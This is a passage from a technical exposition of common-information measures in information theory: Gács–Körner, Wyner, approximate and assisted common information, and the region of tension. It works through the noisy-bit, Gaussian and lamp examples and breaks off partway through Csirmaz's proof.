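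Razenshteyn measures the shortfall through a transmission problem. A sender delivers Xⁿ to one receiver and Yⁿ to another, using a common message of c bits that goes to both and private messages of a and b bits. Each receiver needs enough bits to reconstruct its own sequence, so for the noisy bit a + c and b + c must each be about n or more. If the common message contained only what the sequences truly share, both totals could equal n. Razenshteyn proves that, when the chance of failure is exponentially small,

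a + b + (2 − r)c ≥ 2n

up to terms that are small compared with n. The number r is positive exactly when the support graph is connected, and for the noisy bit it is at least 0.01. Rearranging, the two totals together exceed 2n by at least rc bits, so every 100 bits of common message waste at least one bit. Razenshteyn's theorem covers all pairs in which the values of X are equally likely and so are those of Y.

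Muchnik (1998), in *On common information*, proves a version for individual strings, the setting Romashchenko also used. He shows that every string with enough information can be paired with another that contains about as much, so that no third string carries exactly their mutual information. For some pairs, a third string with u bits of information about one and v bits about the other must contain nearly u + v bits, as it would if the two had nothing in common.

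### A tolerance measured in bits

In the sequence problem, the allowed disagreement shrinks to zero. *Maximum Entropy Functions*, by Salamatian, Cohen and Médard, instead keeps it fixed, in a problem where two correlated sources are compressed for a single receiver. The sources need to send their common part only once. If their versions of it sometimes differ, a helper that sees both can send the receiver corrections. The more corrections the helper can send, the more of their data the sources can treat as common.

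Their approximate Gács–Körner common information is

max H(f(X)) subject to H(f(X)|g(Y)) ≤ δ

Since g may keep all of Y, the condition amounts to H(f(X)|Y) ≤ δ. Q = f(X) therefore has no redundancy error on Alice's side and at most δ bits of it on Bob's. When δ = 0, this is the exact measure.

Tolerating some disagreement restores the common information when the links between components are rare enough. Suppose an edge of probability p joins two components. Alice and Bob can keep using the old component labels, which now differ with probability p, leaving at most h(p) bits of uncertainty. This bound is about 0.011 bits for p = 0.001, and it goes to zero with p.

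For one sample of the noisy bit, Alice can choose only a constant or the bit itself, up to renaming. A constant has zero entropy, both on its own and given Y. The bit has 1 bit of entropy, and H(X|Y) = h(0.005), or about 0.045 bits. The approximate common information therefore jumps from 0 to 1 bit when δ reaches h(0.005).

*Maximum Entropy Functions* also replaces the limit with a penalty, maximising H(f(X)) − λH(f(X)|g(Y)). For the noisy bit, the constant scores 0 and the bit scores 1 − 0.045λ, so the bit is the better choice below λ ≈ 22 and the constant is better above it. For every distribution, the exact component label is the best choice once λ is large enough. A finite λ therefore determines how strong a link between two components must be to merge them.

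Yu and Tan describe a version in which Alice may also flip private coins and the goal is to maximise I(X;Q). This removes the step, but a small amount of information about X leaves Bob with much more uncertainty about Q. For example, suppose Q is 1 in a random 0.3% of the cases where X is 1, and 0 otherwise. Q then carries 0.0015 bits of information about X and leaves Bob with 0.015 bits of uncertainty, ten times as much.

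Finding the best f is difficult for large tables. A variable with 50 values has over 500 trillion possible splits into two groups, and *Maximum Entropy Functions* relates the search to a hard problem of cutting a graph into well-separated parts. As a shortcut, Salamatian, Cohen and Médard take the pair of functions that attains the maximal correlation and cut each at a threshold, putting the values above it in one group and the rest in the other. Repeating this inside each group gives finer labels. With a suitable threshold, the method finds exact components if there are any, but it may not find the best approximate split.

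### Reading the tolerance as a message

Suppose Alice and Bob observe n positions, and we measure δ per position. The step disappears because Alice can use only some of the positions. If she writes down the first 22% of her bits, she has 0.22 bits per position, which requires δ = 0.01. In general, this method gives δ/0.045 bits per position, up to 1.

Over long sequences, H(f(X)|Y) is the number of bits per position that Alice must send for Bob to work out her output with a vanishing chance of error. In 1,000 positions there are about five mismatches, and a message of roughly 45 bits is enough in principle to locate them, although a practical code for 1,000 positions needs more. Without the message, all 1,000 bits match with probability 0.007.

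Rudolf Ahlswede and Csiszár studied exactly this trade. In their problem of common randomness, Alice may send R bits per position, and the players want to end up with as many identical random bits as possible. For messages in one direction that depend only on Alice's sequence, the best rate, as Sudan and colleagues present it, is

max I(Q;X) subject to I(Q;Y|X) = 0 and I(Q;X|Y) ≤ R

The two constrained quantities are the stochastic redundancy errors. One must be zero because Alice produces Q from her own data, and the other may be as large as the message.

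In the scheme, the players agree beforehand on a random list of about 2^(n·I(Q;X)) sequences and divide it into numbered groups. Alice finds a listed sequence that resembles her own to a chosen degree and sends only the number of its group. Bob searches that group for the one sequence that fits his data. Each group has about 2^(n·I(Q;Y)) sequences, few enough for Bob to pick out the right one. The number of groups is the size of the list divided by the size of a group, so sending a group number takes n·I(Q;X|Y) bits.

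For the noisy bit, the best Q is a deliberately blurred copy of X that is wrong with some probability a. It yields 1 − h(a) shared bits and costs h(a + 0.005 − 0.01a) − h(a). Blurring saves communication because Bob's noise adds little to a description that is already rough. The next table compares the options:

| Bits allowed per position | One position at a time | Using a share of the positions | Best one-way code |
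|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| H(X&#124;Y) ≈ 0.045 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is also the value of the approximate common information over long sequences. Alice's choice from the list is a function of her sequence that leaves Bob with I(Q;X|Y) bits of uncertainty per position. Conversely, if a function leaves him with δ bits of uncertainty, she can send him those bits. *Maximum Entropy Functions* suggests that longer sequences would probably improve the relaxed measure, although they do not improve the exact one. For the noisy bit, longer sequences more than double the common information gained by allowing a small tolerance.

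Sudan and colleagues give the slope of the one-way curve at R = 0 as 1/(1 − s*), where s* is a measure of dependence that is never smaller than the square of the maximal correlation. For the noisy bit, s* equals that square, 0.9801, so near R = 0, each bit sent yields about 50 shared bits. If X and Y have exact common information, s* is 1 and the slope is infinite, because some bits can be shared without communication.

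*Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014) proves that when the correlation is imperfect, agreeing on k bits requires communication proportional to k, even if Alice and Bob can talk back and forth. The proof turns any such conversation into a scheme without communication, with a lower chance of agreement, and then applies Bogdanov and Mossel's bound.

### What a choice of δ commits one to

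With one sample of the noisy bit, an analyst finds that Alice and Bob share nothing if δ is set to 0.04, but a whole bit if it is set to 0.05. The probability table gives no reason to prefer either value. Reporting the whole curve avoids the choice but doesn't identify a single shared variable.

With this tolerance, up to δ bits of private information also count as shared. If X and Y are independent, H(f(X)|Y) equals H(f(X)), so any function with entropy up to δ qualifies. Over long sequences, two independent sources therefore have an approximate common information of δ. Subtracting H(f(X)|Y) from H(f(X)) removes this effect and leaves I(f(X);Y), which cannot exceed the mutual information I(X;Y). In the communication problem, Sudan and colleagues identify the same difference as roughly the rate at which Alice and Bob can make a secret key. The message is subtracted because an eavesdropper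 may have read it.

The result can also depend on which observer's view the function uses. Suppose we add to Alice's camera a warning light that is on with probability 0.001 and that Bob cannot see. With δ = 0.012, f(X) may include the light, which raises the result from 1 bit to about 1.011 bits. If we look for a function of Bob's view instead, the result stays at 1 bit. *Maximum Entropy Functions* notes that the two directions give different answers in general but agree when the probability table is symmetric.

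For anyone looking for a shared concept, the loss of uniqueness matters most. The exact common variable is unique up to the names of its values. Suppose Alice and Bob observe two independent noisy bits, with an allowance of δ = 0.05. Keeping one bit uses 0.045 of the allowance, and keeping both would use 0.091, so the best f is either the first bit or the second. These two choices are equally good and independent of each other. Over 1,000 positions, Alice can read off any 22%, and the bits produced from a random list depend on the list. Two analysts who use the same data and the same δ can therefore agree on the amount shared and still choose unrelated variables. Learned versions, which a later section examines, need a further rule to choose between them.

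Finally, allowing δ gives exact agreement only if someone sends the bits. Two observers who never communicate can use f(X) as an approximate common variable, but Bob has to guess its value. In the noisy bit example, he is wrong once in 200 positions. That may be harmless if each position is used separately, but complete agreement over a long sequence is very unlikely.

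## How much information does it take to explain the whole dependence?

A shared variable with a tolerance δ still has to come out nearly the same for Alice and Bob. Wyner's measure drops this requirement. Neither of them needs to be able to work out Q, as long as Q explains why their views are correlated, so that the two views are independent for anyone who knows Q. Many variables do this. Q = X always does, because someone who knows X has nothing left to learn about it from Y. Wyner therefore looks for the explanation that carries the least information about the views:

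C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Q), where I(X;Y|Q) = 0.

Yu and Tan explain that if X has m possible values and Y has n, Q never needs more than mn values, so the minimum exists. Braun, Jain and colleagues (2013), in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank*, note that C cannot exceed H(X) or H(Y). This holds because Q = X and Q = Y both qualify. For the noisy bit, C is at most 1 bit.

### Faking the pair in two places

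Wyner gave this minimum two practical meanings. The first is the number of shared random bits per position that Alice and Bob need if they are far apart and want to produce two long sequences that look like n real draws of (X,Y). Each can flip any number of private coins, but the correlation has to come from the bits that both receive.

For the noisy bit, 1 bit per position is enough. Both receive the same random sequence, Alice writes it down, and Bob adds the noise himself. A cheaper scheme uses a better Q:

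1. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a random list of 2^(nR) sequences of Q-values.
2. The nR shared random bits pick one sequence from the list.
3. Alice turns each Q-value into an X-value with her own coins, using p(x|q), and Bob does the same with p(y|q).

The list can leave out most sequences of Q-values because the private coins let each listed sequence lead to about 2^(n·H(X,Y|Q)) pairs of outputs. There are about 2^(n·H(X,Y)) typical pairs to cover, so the list needs about 2^(n·H(X,Y)) / 2^(n·H(X,Y|Q)) = 2^(n·I(X,Y;Q)) sequences. The soft-covering lemma makes this count precise and guarantees that any R above I(X,Y;Q) works. Wyner proved that every scheme needs at least C shared bits per position.

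The threshold at C is sharp. Yu and Tan measure the quality of the fake by total variation distance, the largest difference between the real and fake probabilities of any event. At rates above C, good schemes reduce this distance to 0 exponentially fast, but at rates below C it approaches 1 exponentially fast whatever Alice and Bob do, so accepting a less accurate fake does not lower the required rate.

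### The shared link in a network

The second meaning comes from a network that Wyner studied with Robert Gray, which has the same layout as Razenshteyn's transmission problem. An encoder takes both sequences as input and sends a shared message to both receivers and a private message to each, so that the first receiver can reconstruct Xⁿ and the second Yⁿ.

Any choice of Q gives a workable set of rates. The shared message describes Q at I(X,Y;Q) bits per position, and the private messages fill in the rest at H(X|Q) and H(Y|Q). Their total is

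I(X,Y;Q) + H(X|Q) + H(Y|Q) = H(X,Y) + I(X;Y|Q).

No encoder can use fewer than H(X,Y) bits in total, so the mediation error is the number of bits the network uses beyond that minimum. Wyner common information is the size of the smallest shared message that lets the network reach the minimum. For 1,000 positions of the noisy bit, the encoder sends about 995 shared bits to both receivers and about 25 private bits to each, which adds up to the 1,045 bits in the pair.

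The same network gives Gács–Körner common information under a stricter limit on waste: it is the largest shared message for which neither receiver takes in more bits than its own sequence requires. In the example above, Alice's receiver takes in 1,020 bits to reconstruct a 1,000-bit sequence. The extra 20 bits are the redundancy error I(Q;Y|X), which is information about Bob's view that the shared message contains but Alice's receiver does not need. A later section covers the region of tension, which describes all three kinds of waste together.

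### The order of the three measures

The first section showed that Gács–Körner common information never exceeds mutual information. To place Wyner's measure, split I(X,Y;Q) with the chain rule. For any Q,

I(X,Y;Q) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Q) + I(Q;Y|X) + I(Q;X|Y).

If Q explains all of the dependence, the second term on the right is zero. What remains is the mutual information plus the two redundancy errors, an identity that Braun and colleagues also prove. Neither error can be negative, so

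Gács–Körner ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ Wyner.

The gap on the right is the smallest total redundancy error that any complete explanation can have.

If Wyner's measure equals the mutual information, the best Q has no redundancy errors. We saw earlier that such a Q can carry no more information about the views than the component label of the support graph does, so Wyner's measure is no larger than Gács and Körner's, and all three quantities are equal. If instead Gács and Körner's measure equals the mutual information, X and Y are independent given the component label. The label is then a complete explanation, and all three are again equal. The measures therefore coincide exactly when the component label explains all of the dependence, and otherwise all three differ.

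Wang and colleagues give a test for whether the three measures coincide. The test merges values of X that predict the same distribution for Y, and does the same for Y. The measures coincide exactly when the merged variables determine each other. In the room, the state of Alice's window doesn't change what she expects Bob to see, so her four values merge into "lamp on" and "lamp off". Bob's values merge in the same way, so the merged variables determine each other and the measures coincide. In the noisy bit, no values merge and neither view determines the other, so the measures differ.

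### A flipped bit

Let X be a fair bit and let Y differ from it with probability a. Because

C(X;Y) = H(X,Y) − max [H(X|Q) + H(Y|Q)],

the best explanation leaves each view as uncertain as possible.

We code the bits as −1 and +1 and write s and t for the averages of X and Y given a particular value of Q. Because X and Y are independent given Q, the average of XY given that value is st. The average of st over Q must therefore equal 1 − 2a, the correlation of X and Y.

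A bit with average s has entropy h((1−s)/2), which falls at an increasing rate as s² grows. Letting s² vary with Q therefore lowers the average entropy, so s² and t² should both be constant. They should also be as small as possible. Since s² + t² is at least 2st, and st averages 1 − 2a, the averages of s² and t² add up to at least 2(1 − 2a), with equality only if s and t are always equal. The best choice is therefore s = t = ±√(1 − 2a), with the two signs equally likely because X is fair.

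This describes a hidden fair bit Q that Alice and Bob each see through their own noise. Each view differs from Q with the same probability,

b = (1 − √(1 − 2a))/2,

and the two independent errors make the views differ from each other with probability 2b(1 − b) = a. Wyner common information is then

C(X;Y) = 1 + h(a) − 2h(b).

| Probability a that the views differ | Hidden noise b | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
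|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 (the noisy bit) | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.3 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original description of the noisy bit put all the noise on Bob's side. The explanation that needs the least information splits the noise equally between the two views, so each differs from Q in roughly one of every 400 positions. It needs only 0.005 bits less than Q = X here, but 0.127 bits less when a = 0.1.

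### Gaussian views

Almost the same argument works for a Gaussian pair with means 0, variances 1 and positive correlation ρ. (If the correlation is negative, |ρ| takes the place of ρ.) Let s and t again be the averages of X and Y given Q. The average of st must be ρ, so the averages of s² and t² add up to at least 2ρ. The variances of X and Y given Q therefore add up to at most 2(1 − ρ) on average.

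For a given variance, a Gaussian variable has the largest differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. Given Q, the two views can therefore keep at most log₂(2πe(1 − ρ)) bits of it between them. The pair starts with ½ log₂((2πe)²(1 − ρ²)), and subtracting gives

C(X;Y) = ½ log₂((1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ)²) = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The following construction reaches this value, with Q, N₁ and N₂ independent Gaussians of variance 1:

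X = √ρ Q + √(1 − ρ) N₁ and Y = √ρ Q + √(1 − ρ) N₂

Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, derive the same formula with a harder proof. Their proof also covers explanations that may leave some of the dependence unexplained, which a later section discusses.

A full explanation takes log₂(1 + ρ) bits more than the pair's mutual information, which is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99, it takes about 3.82 bits, compared with 2.83 bits of mutual information. The excess approaches 1 bit as ρ approaches 1.

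Two thermometers in one room show why the excess does not go away. Let Q be the true temperature, suitably scaled. One reading leaves Q with variance 1 − ρ, and both together leave it with (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), about half as much when ρ is near 1. Halving the variance provides half a bit of information, so even when the thermometers are very accurate, each reading adds nearly half a bit about Q beyond what the other provides.

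At the other extreme, explaining the dependence between weakly correlated views takes far more bits than their mutual information. For small ρ, Wyner's measure shrinks in proportion to ρ and mutual information shrinks faster, in proportion to ρ². At ρ = 0.01, the explanation takes about 0.0144 bits, 200 times the mutual information.

When the views are continuous, each receiver in the network can reconstruct its sequence only approximately, because no finite message can reproduce a real number exactly. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) extends the measure to continuous variables and links it to this kind of lossy compression. Yu and Tan give conditions under which the shared message still needs exactly C bits per position whenever the permitted error is small enough.

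### Why it survives noise

The noise in the noisy bit lowers Wyner's measure only from 1 bit to 0.995. The measure is continuous on any fixed finite alphabet because an explanation of one distribution needs only a small change to explain a nearby one.

Suppose every entry of a probability table keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of its old value. We can then draw from the new table by drawing from the old one with probability 1 − η, and from some leftover table otherwise. In the first case, let the new Q be the old Q. In the second, let it report both views in full. The views are independent given the new Q, which carries at most

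C + h(η) + η log₂(mn)

bits about them, where C is the old value. This tends to C as η goes to zero. Exchanging the two tables limits the change in the other direction.

Some entries may shrink by a larger fraction or vanish. If the change in the table is small, these entries were already tiny. In the old explanation, such an entry comes from products p(x|q)p(y|q), one for each value q of Q. Setting the smaller factor in each product to zero removes the entry and changes the old explanation only slightly. The patch then works as before.

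The patch idea comes from Wang and colleagues, but their short proof skips this last step. They keep the old Q whenever the old and new pairs coincide, and selecting those cases can make independent views dependent. The result holds once the proof includes the step.

### The cheapest explanation as a shared concept

Wyner's measure always provides a variable that accounts for the whole correlation, which neither mutual information nor the exact measure can do for the noisy bit. It is less convincing as a description of what Alice and Bob have in common, partly because it can be larger than their mutual information. Yu and Tan report Cuff's solution for a fair bit that reaches Bob either intact or as a blank. If a fraction p of the copies are blank, the mutual information is 1 − p bits, but Wyner common information stays at one bit until p reaches 1/2. At that point, it is twice the mutual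 information.

The best Q may also be impossible to compute from the views. In the noisy bit, Alice can guess Q from her view and be wrong in one position in 400. Even someone who sees both views cannot always determine Q, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the one position in 200 where the views differ. The definition allows this because it only requires Q to explain the data.

The hidden state that explains the dependence with the least information need not be the real cause. In the example of two lamps on one power supply, the state of the supply explains all of the dependence and carries about 0.549 bits about the lamps. Suppose instead that the hidden state is "high" with probability 4/29 and "low" otherwise, and that each lamp shines independently with probability 7/8 in the high state and 3/20 in the low one. This gives the same probabilities for all four combinations of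 light and dark, but the hidden state carries only about 0.347 bits. The supply carries more information because both lamps are certain to be dark when it is off. Minimising information favours hidden states that leave the lamps uncertain, whether or not anything in the building corresponds to them.

Finally, two people looking for the explanation that uses the least information may find different ones. Suppose a point lands at random on the outline of a square. Alice learns which corner is nearest, and Bob learns which side the point is on. Each of the four corners can occur with two sides, so there are eight equally likely combinations. Their two observations together contain 3 bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

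Given any value of Q, the views are independent, so every corner still possible must be able to occur with every side still possible. On a square, this allows one corner with one or both of its sides, or one side with one or both of its corners. Q therefore leaves at most 1 of the 3 bits open and must carry at least 2. Alice's corner and Bob's side are each explanations of exactly 2 bits, so both are optimal, although their mutual information is only 1 bit. An agent that settled on corners and one that settled on sides would have equally good explanations but could not translate one into the other.

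### Finding the best explanation

A formula for the minimum is known for only a few families of distributions. Sula and Gastpar attribute the difficulty to a non-convex search space. The quantity to minimise is convex in the rule p(q|x,y) that produces Q, but the set of permitted rules is not convex, because averaging two rules that each make the views independent given Q usually gives one that does not. A numerical search can therefore stop at an explanation that no small adjustment improves, even though another requires less information. Methods that learn Q from data, discussed in a later section, have the same problem.

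Braun and colleagues formulate the search in terms of tables. Given a value of Q, the joint table of X and Y is a product table, meaning that each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. An explanation is therefore a way to write the original table as a weighted average of product tables. Wyner common information is the entropy of the original table minus the highest average entropy of the product tables in any such mixture. In this form the weights enter the problem linearly, but there are infinitely many product tables to choose from. This form also has a dual, which can be used to prove that every explanation needs at least a given number of bits.

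The nonnegative rank of a table is the smallest number of product tables that can make it up. Since a Q with r values has at most log₂ r bits of entropy, Wyner common information is at most the logarithm of this rank. For the square, the rank is 4, so this bound equals the 2 bits found above. The bound can also be much larger than the common information. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same symbol, and each of its m possible values is twice as likely as the one before. The rank is m, which can be arbitrarily large, but the common information is less than 2 bits because a few values account for nearly all of the probability.

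The difference disappears over long sequences. Braun and colleagues show that if a small error is allowed in the table for n positions, the number of product tables needed grows like 2^(nC). This matches the scheme for faking the pair, where each sequence on the agreed list produces one product table. Computing the nonnegative rank exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large tables. This does not by itself show that Wyner's quantity is equally hard to compute.

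### Exact fakes and infinite values

Wyner lets the faked sequences have slightly wrong probabilities. Kumar, Li and El Gamal required exact probabilities, but let the number of shared bits vary and counted the average. The resulting exact common information is never below Wyner's. They left open whether it could be higher, and Yu and Tan proved that it can. For the flipped bit, the difference is 2b² log₂((1 − a)/a), which is 0.018 bits at a = 0.1 and about 0.0001 bits for the noisy bit. They reached this answer through Rényi common information, which fixes the number of shared bits and measures the error in the faked sequences' probabilities with a Rényi divergence, whose order can be adjusted. Orders above 0 and up to 1 give Wyner's value. Higher orders give more weight to sequences that turn up too often, and can need more shared bits. At infinite order, where only the worst such sequence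 counts, the rate equals the exact common information.

Continuous variables cause a different problem when the views share a real number exactly. Let X = (X′,V) and Y = (Y′,V), where X′, Y′ and V are independent Gaussian variables. Any complete explanation must determine V, which takes infinitely many bits, so Wyner common information is infinite. It is also infinite when the views share ten such numbers, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

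Li, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Common Information Dimension*, propose counting the shared real numbers instead of the bits. They look for the shortest list of real numbers that, with a finite number of extra bits, makes the views independent. They also restrict how the list may depend on the views, for example to linear functions, since otherwise the digits of a single real number could encode all the others. For Gaussian views and linear functions, the answer is

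rank(Σ_X) + rank(Σ_Y) − rank(Σ),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the two views and Σ is that of the pair. In the example, this is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The dimension also governs what happens just short of the infinite case. Li and colleagues prove that, as a Gaussian pair approaches one with exactly shared components, its Wyner common information grows in proportion to the number of those components.

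## What does assisted common information measure?

For the noisy bit, Gács and Körner's requirement leaves Alice and Bob with only a constant, which explains none of the dependence between their views. Wyner's requirement gives a hidden bit that explains all of it, but neither Alice nor Bob can always work out that bit. Many variables lie between these two. In *Assisted Common Information with Applications to Secure Two-Party Computation*, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2010) compare them all by letting someone who has seen both views help Alice and Bob agree, and counting the bits of help.

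### A helper who sees both views

Alice again sees a long sequence Xⁿ, Bob sees the matching sequence Yⁿ, and they cannot communicate. The helper, whom the paper calls a genie, sees both sequences.

1. The helper sends Alice a message of R₁ bits per position and sends Bob a separate message of R₂ bits per position.
2. Alice computes an output from Xⁿ and her message, and Bob computes one from Yⁿ and his.
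3. The two outputs must match, except with a probability that goes to zero as n grows.

Two numbers, both measured per position, describe the result. The common information rate is the entropy of the agreed output. The residual information is the dependence between Xⁿ and Yⁿ that remains once the output is known.

The common information rate alone can mislead, because it can be positive even when X and Y are independent. If they are independent fair bits, for example, the helper can send Bob a copy of Alice's sequence. Alice and Bob then agree on 1 bit per position, but Bob learned all of those bits from the helper.

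In a longer paper, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, prove that a variable Q for a single position is enough to describe what the helper can achieve. Leaving aside schemes that waste bits, the attainable rates are

- R₁ = I(Q;Y|X), which is what Alice's view fails to settle about Q
- R₂ = I(Q;X|Y), which is what Bob's view fails to settle about Q
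- I(Q;X,Y) for the common information
- I(X;Y|Q) for the residual information.

The scheme resembles the one-way code described earlier. Everyone agrees beforehand on a random list of about 2^(n·I(Q;X,Y)) sequences, and the helper picks one that fits both views. Alice can pick it out on her own from about 2^(n·I(Q;X)) candidates, so the helper divides the list into groups of that size and sends her the group number. The group number takes I(Q;X,Y) − I(Q;X) = I(Q;Y|X) bits per position. Bob receives a group number from a different division of the same list.

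For 1,000 positions of the noisy bit, the helper can send Bob the same message of roughly 45 bits that Alice sent him in the earlier example, so that both observers have Alice's whole sequence. The helper can instead send each observer about 20 bits, which is enough in principle for them to agree on a version of Wyner's hidden sequence. That sequence also explains all of the dependence.

When the helper sends messages only to Bob, R₁ is zero and the best common information rate is the same as when Alice sends the messages herself, so the helper gains no advantage from also seeing Bob's sequence.

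When both rates are zero, the best common information rate is the Gács–Körner value. This needed a proof because the helper can still send some bits at a rate of zero, such as √n bits for n positions, which is a million bits for a trillion positions. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran show that such messages do not raise the common information rate. At zero rates, both redundancy errors of Q must be zero, and we saw earlier that such a Q carries no more information about the views than the component label does.

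### Three errors and one region

Each Q has two redundancy errors and a mediation error, which together form a triple:

(I(Q;Y|X), I(Q;X|Y), I(X;Y|Q))

The region of tension contains the triples of all possible Q, together with every triple that is at least as large in all three coordinates. The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell, in their stochastic form, are variables whose triples lie at or near the origin. For the noisy bit, some of the triples are:

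| Choice of Q | Alice's redundancy error | Bob's redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.955 |
| X | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Y | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| The whole pair (X,Y) | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |

The first three choices work for every pair of variables, so any two of the three errors can be zero together. All three can be zero only if the variables are independent given the component label, which is when Gács–Körner common information, mutual information and Wyner common information are equal.

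Both classical measures can be read from the boundary of the region:

- The lowest point on the third axis has height I(X;Y) minus the Gács–Körner common information. For the noisy bit, this height is 0.955.
- Among the points with zero mediation error, the smallest total redundancy error is the Wyner common information minus I(X;Y). For the noisy bit, this total is 0.040.

The region also meets the other two axes. On the first, only Alice receives help, and the agreed variable Q must explain all of the dependence between X and Y. The best Q is Bob's Y after merging any values that give the same distribution for X. In the noisy bit, no values merge, so Q is Y and Alice needs 0.045 bits of help.

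Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2011), in *Assisted Common Information*, relate this point to a compression problem. Suppose one encoder describes Xⁿ with H(X|Y) bits per position, the minimum for a receiver who knows Yⁿ. A second encoder must then describe Yⁿ to the receiver with I(X;Y) bits per position plus the distance along the first axis. For the noisy bit, this is 0.955 + 0.045 = 1 bit, so the second encoder must send all of Y, although Y contains only 0.955 bits of information about X.

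The region is always convex. To reach a point between the triples of Q₁ and Q₂, we can flip a coin to choose between Q₁ and Q₂, and define a new Q that records both the coin and the chosen variable. Its errors are weighted averages of the errors of Q₁ and Q₂.

### The identity that links the errors

The comparison of Wyner's measure with mutual information used an identity for the three errors. To derive it, ask how much Q and X together reveal about Y. The chain rule lets us count X first or Q first:

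I(X;Y) + I(Q;Y|X) = I(Q;Y) + I(X;Y|Q)

The chain rule also gives Bob's redundancy error:

I(Q;X|Y) = I(Q;X,Y) − I(Q;Y)

Adding the two equations cancels I(Q;Y), which leaves

I(Q;Y|X) + I(Q;X|Y) = I(Q;X,Y) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Q).

The total redundancy error is therefore the information in Q, minus the mutual information of the views, plus any dependence between the views that Q doesn't explain. For Wyner's hidden bit, this is 0.995 − 0.955 + 0 = 0.040 bits.

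The 2026 essay *approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the identity in the same way and calls it a "sum rule". Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran had already listed it in 2012 among the simple facts they used repeatedly. Their 2010 paper used the same arithmetic to convert common information rates into residual information, and it stated the special case of zero mediation error. The essay adds the interpretation of the identity as a limit on how natural a latent can be. It also combines the identity with a known result to find the exact boundary for Gaussian views, which the next section covers.

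The identity also helps to connect the region to the Gray–Wyner network from the previous section. Let the shared message have R_C bits per position, and let the private messages to Alice's and Bob's receivers have R_A and R_B. In 2011, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran turned these rates into a triple by comparing three totals with their minimum values:

- Alice's receiver takes in R_A + R_C bits and needs at least H(X).
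- Bob's receiver takes in R_B + R_C bits and needs at least H(Y).
- The encoder sends R_A + R_B + R_C bits and must send at least H(X,Y).

The three excesses are the coordinates of the triple. With Wyner's hidden bit as Q, the noisy bit's network rates of about 0.025, 0.025 and 0.995 become (0.020, 0.020, 0), as in the table. Applying this map to all attainable network rates, then adding every larger triple, gives exactly the region of tension. The map is affine (it only takes weighted sums of the rates and adds constants), so the boundary of the network's region determines that of the region of tension.

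### Why the exact measure jumps

The region of tension changes only slightly when the distribution does. Let two distributions on the same alphabets, with m and n values, have total variation distance ε. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that if we take any point in one region and increase all three coordinates by

δ = 2h(ε) + ε log₂ max(m,n),

we get a point in the other region. Their proof uses the same rule p(q|x,y) for both distributions and pairs up their samples so that they coincide with probability 1 − ε. Recording whether they coincide changes each error by at most h(ε) for each distribution, and the cases where they differ add at most ε log₂ max(m,n).

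For a perfect copy, the region includes the origin. The noisy bit is at distance 0.005 from the perfect copy, so δ is about 0.096 and its region must include (0.096, 0.096, 0.096). It also includes (0.020, 0.020, 0), which is closer to the origin.

But Gács–Körner common information depends only on the point where the region meets the third axis. That point does not approach the origin as the noise becomes small:

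| Probability that a fresh bit replaces the copy | Lowest point on the third axis | Lowest point on the second axis | Each redundancy error of Wyner's hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.114 |

At the smallest positive noise level in the table, we can explain everything if we allow redundancy errors of 0.003 bits, but nothing if we require them to be zero. This is consistent with the continuity theorem, which allows all three coordinates to vary and so does not rule out a jump along an axis, where two of them must stay exactly zero.

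The boundary falls steeply near the third axis. Let Q be a faint copy of the two views' shared value where they agree, and a coin flip where they differ. If Q is faint enough, each bit of help, split equally between Alice and Bob, gives them about 1/(2 × 0.005) = 100 shared bits and, by the identity, removes about 99 bits of unexplained dependence. Halving the noise roughly doubles this reduction, so the drop becomes steeper and moves closer to the axis as the noise shrinks. When the noise disappears, the lowest point on the axis falls to zero.

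The points on the other two axes can jump as well. In the room with the lamp, all three axis points are at the origin. Suppose Alice's window depends very slightly on Bob's door. Bob's values that differ only in the door no longer predict exactly the same distribution for Alice's view, so they no longer merge. If only Alice receives help, the agreed variable must include the door, and the help she needs jumps from 0 to almost 1 bit, even though the lamp alone still accounts for nearly all of the dependence. The cryptographers Wolf and Wullschleger had used the three axis points before the region was defined, and Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran introduced the full region partly because nearly identical distributions can have very different axis points.

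Their own example is equivalent to the room with the lamp, except that the cameras disagree about the lamp with probability δ (not the bound above). For δ = 0.05, they plot the pairs of rates at which the helper can leave no dependence unexplained, and describe these as nearly all of the positive quadrant. That is somewhat generous, because the helper has to send about 0.114 bits per position to each observer, or 0.286 bits if only one receives help, to make them agree on a variable of about 1 bit. But the help needed shrinks steadily to zero with δ, which the exact measure doesn't show.

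### Csirmaz's short proof

The region gives a quick proof of the Gács–Körner theorem that long sequences do not raise the rate of common information. Csirmaz starts with a variable Q for n positions that carries at least n(R − ε) bits and leaves less than nε bits of uncertainty to someone who knows either sequence. The proof then has four steps:

1. Both redundancy errors of Q are below nε. The identity then limits its mediation error to n(I(X;Y) − R + 3ε).
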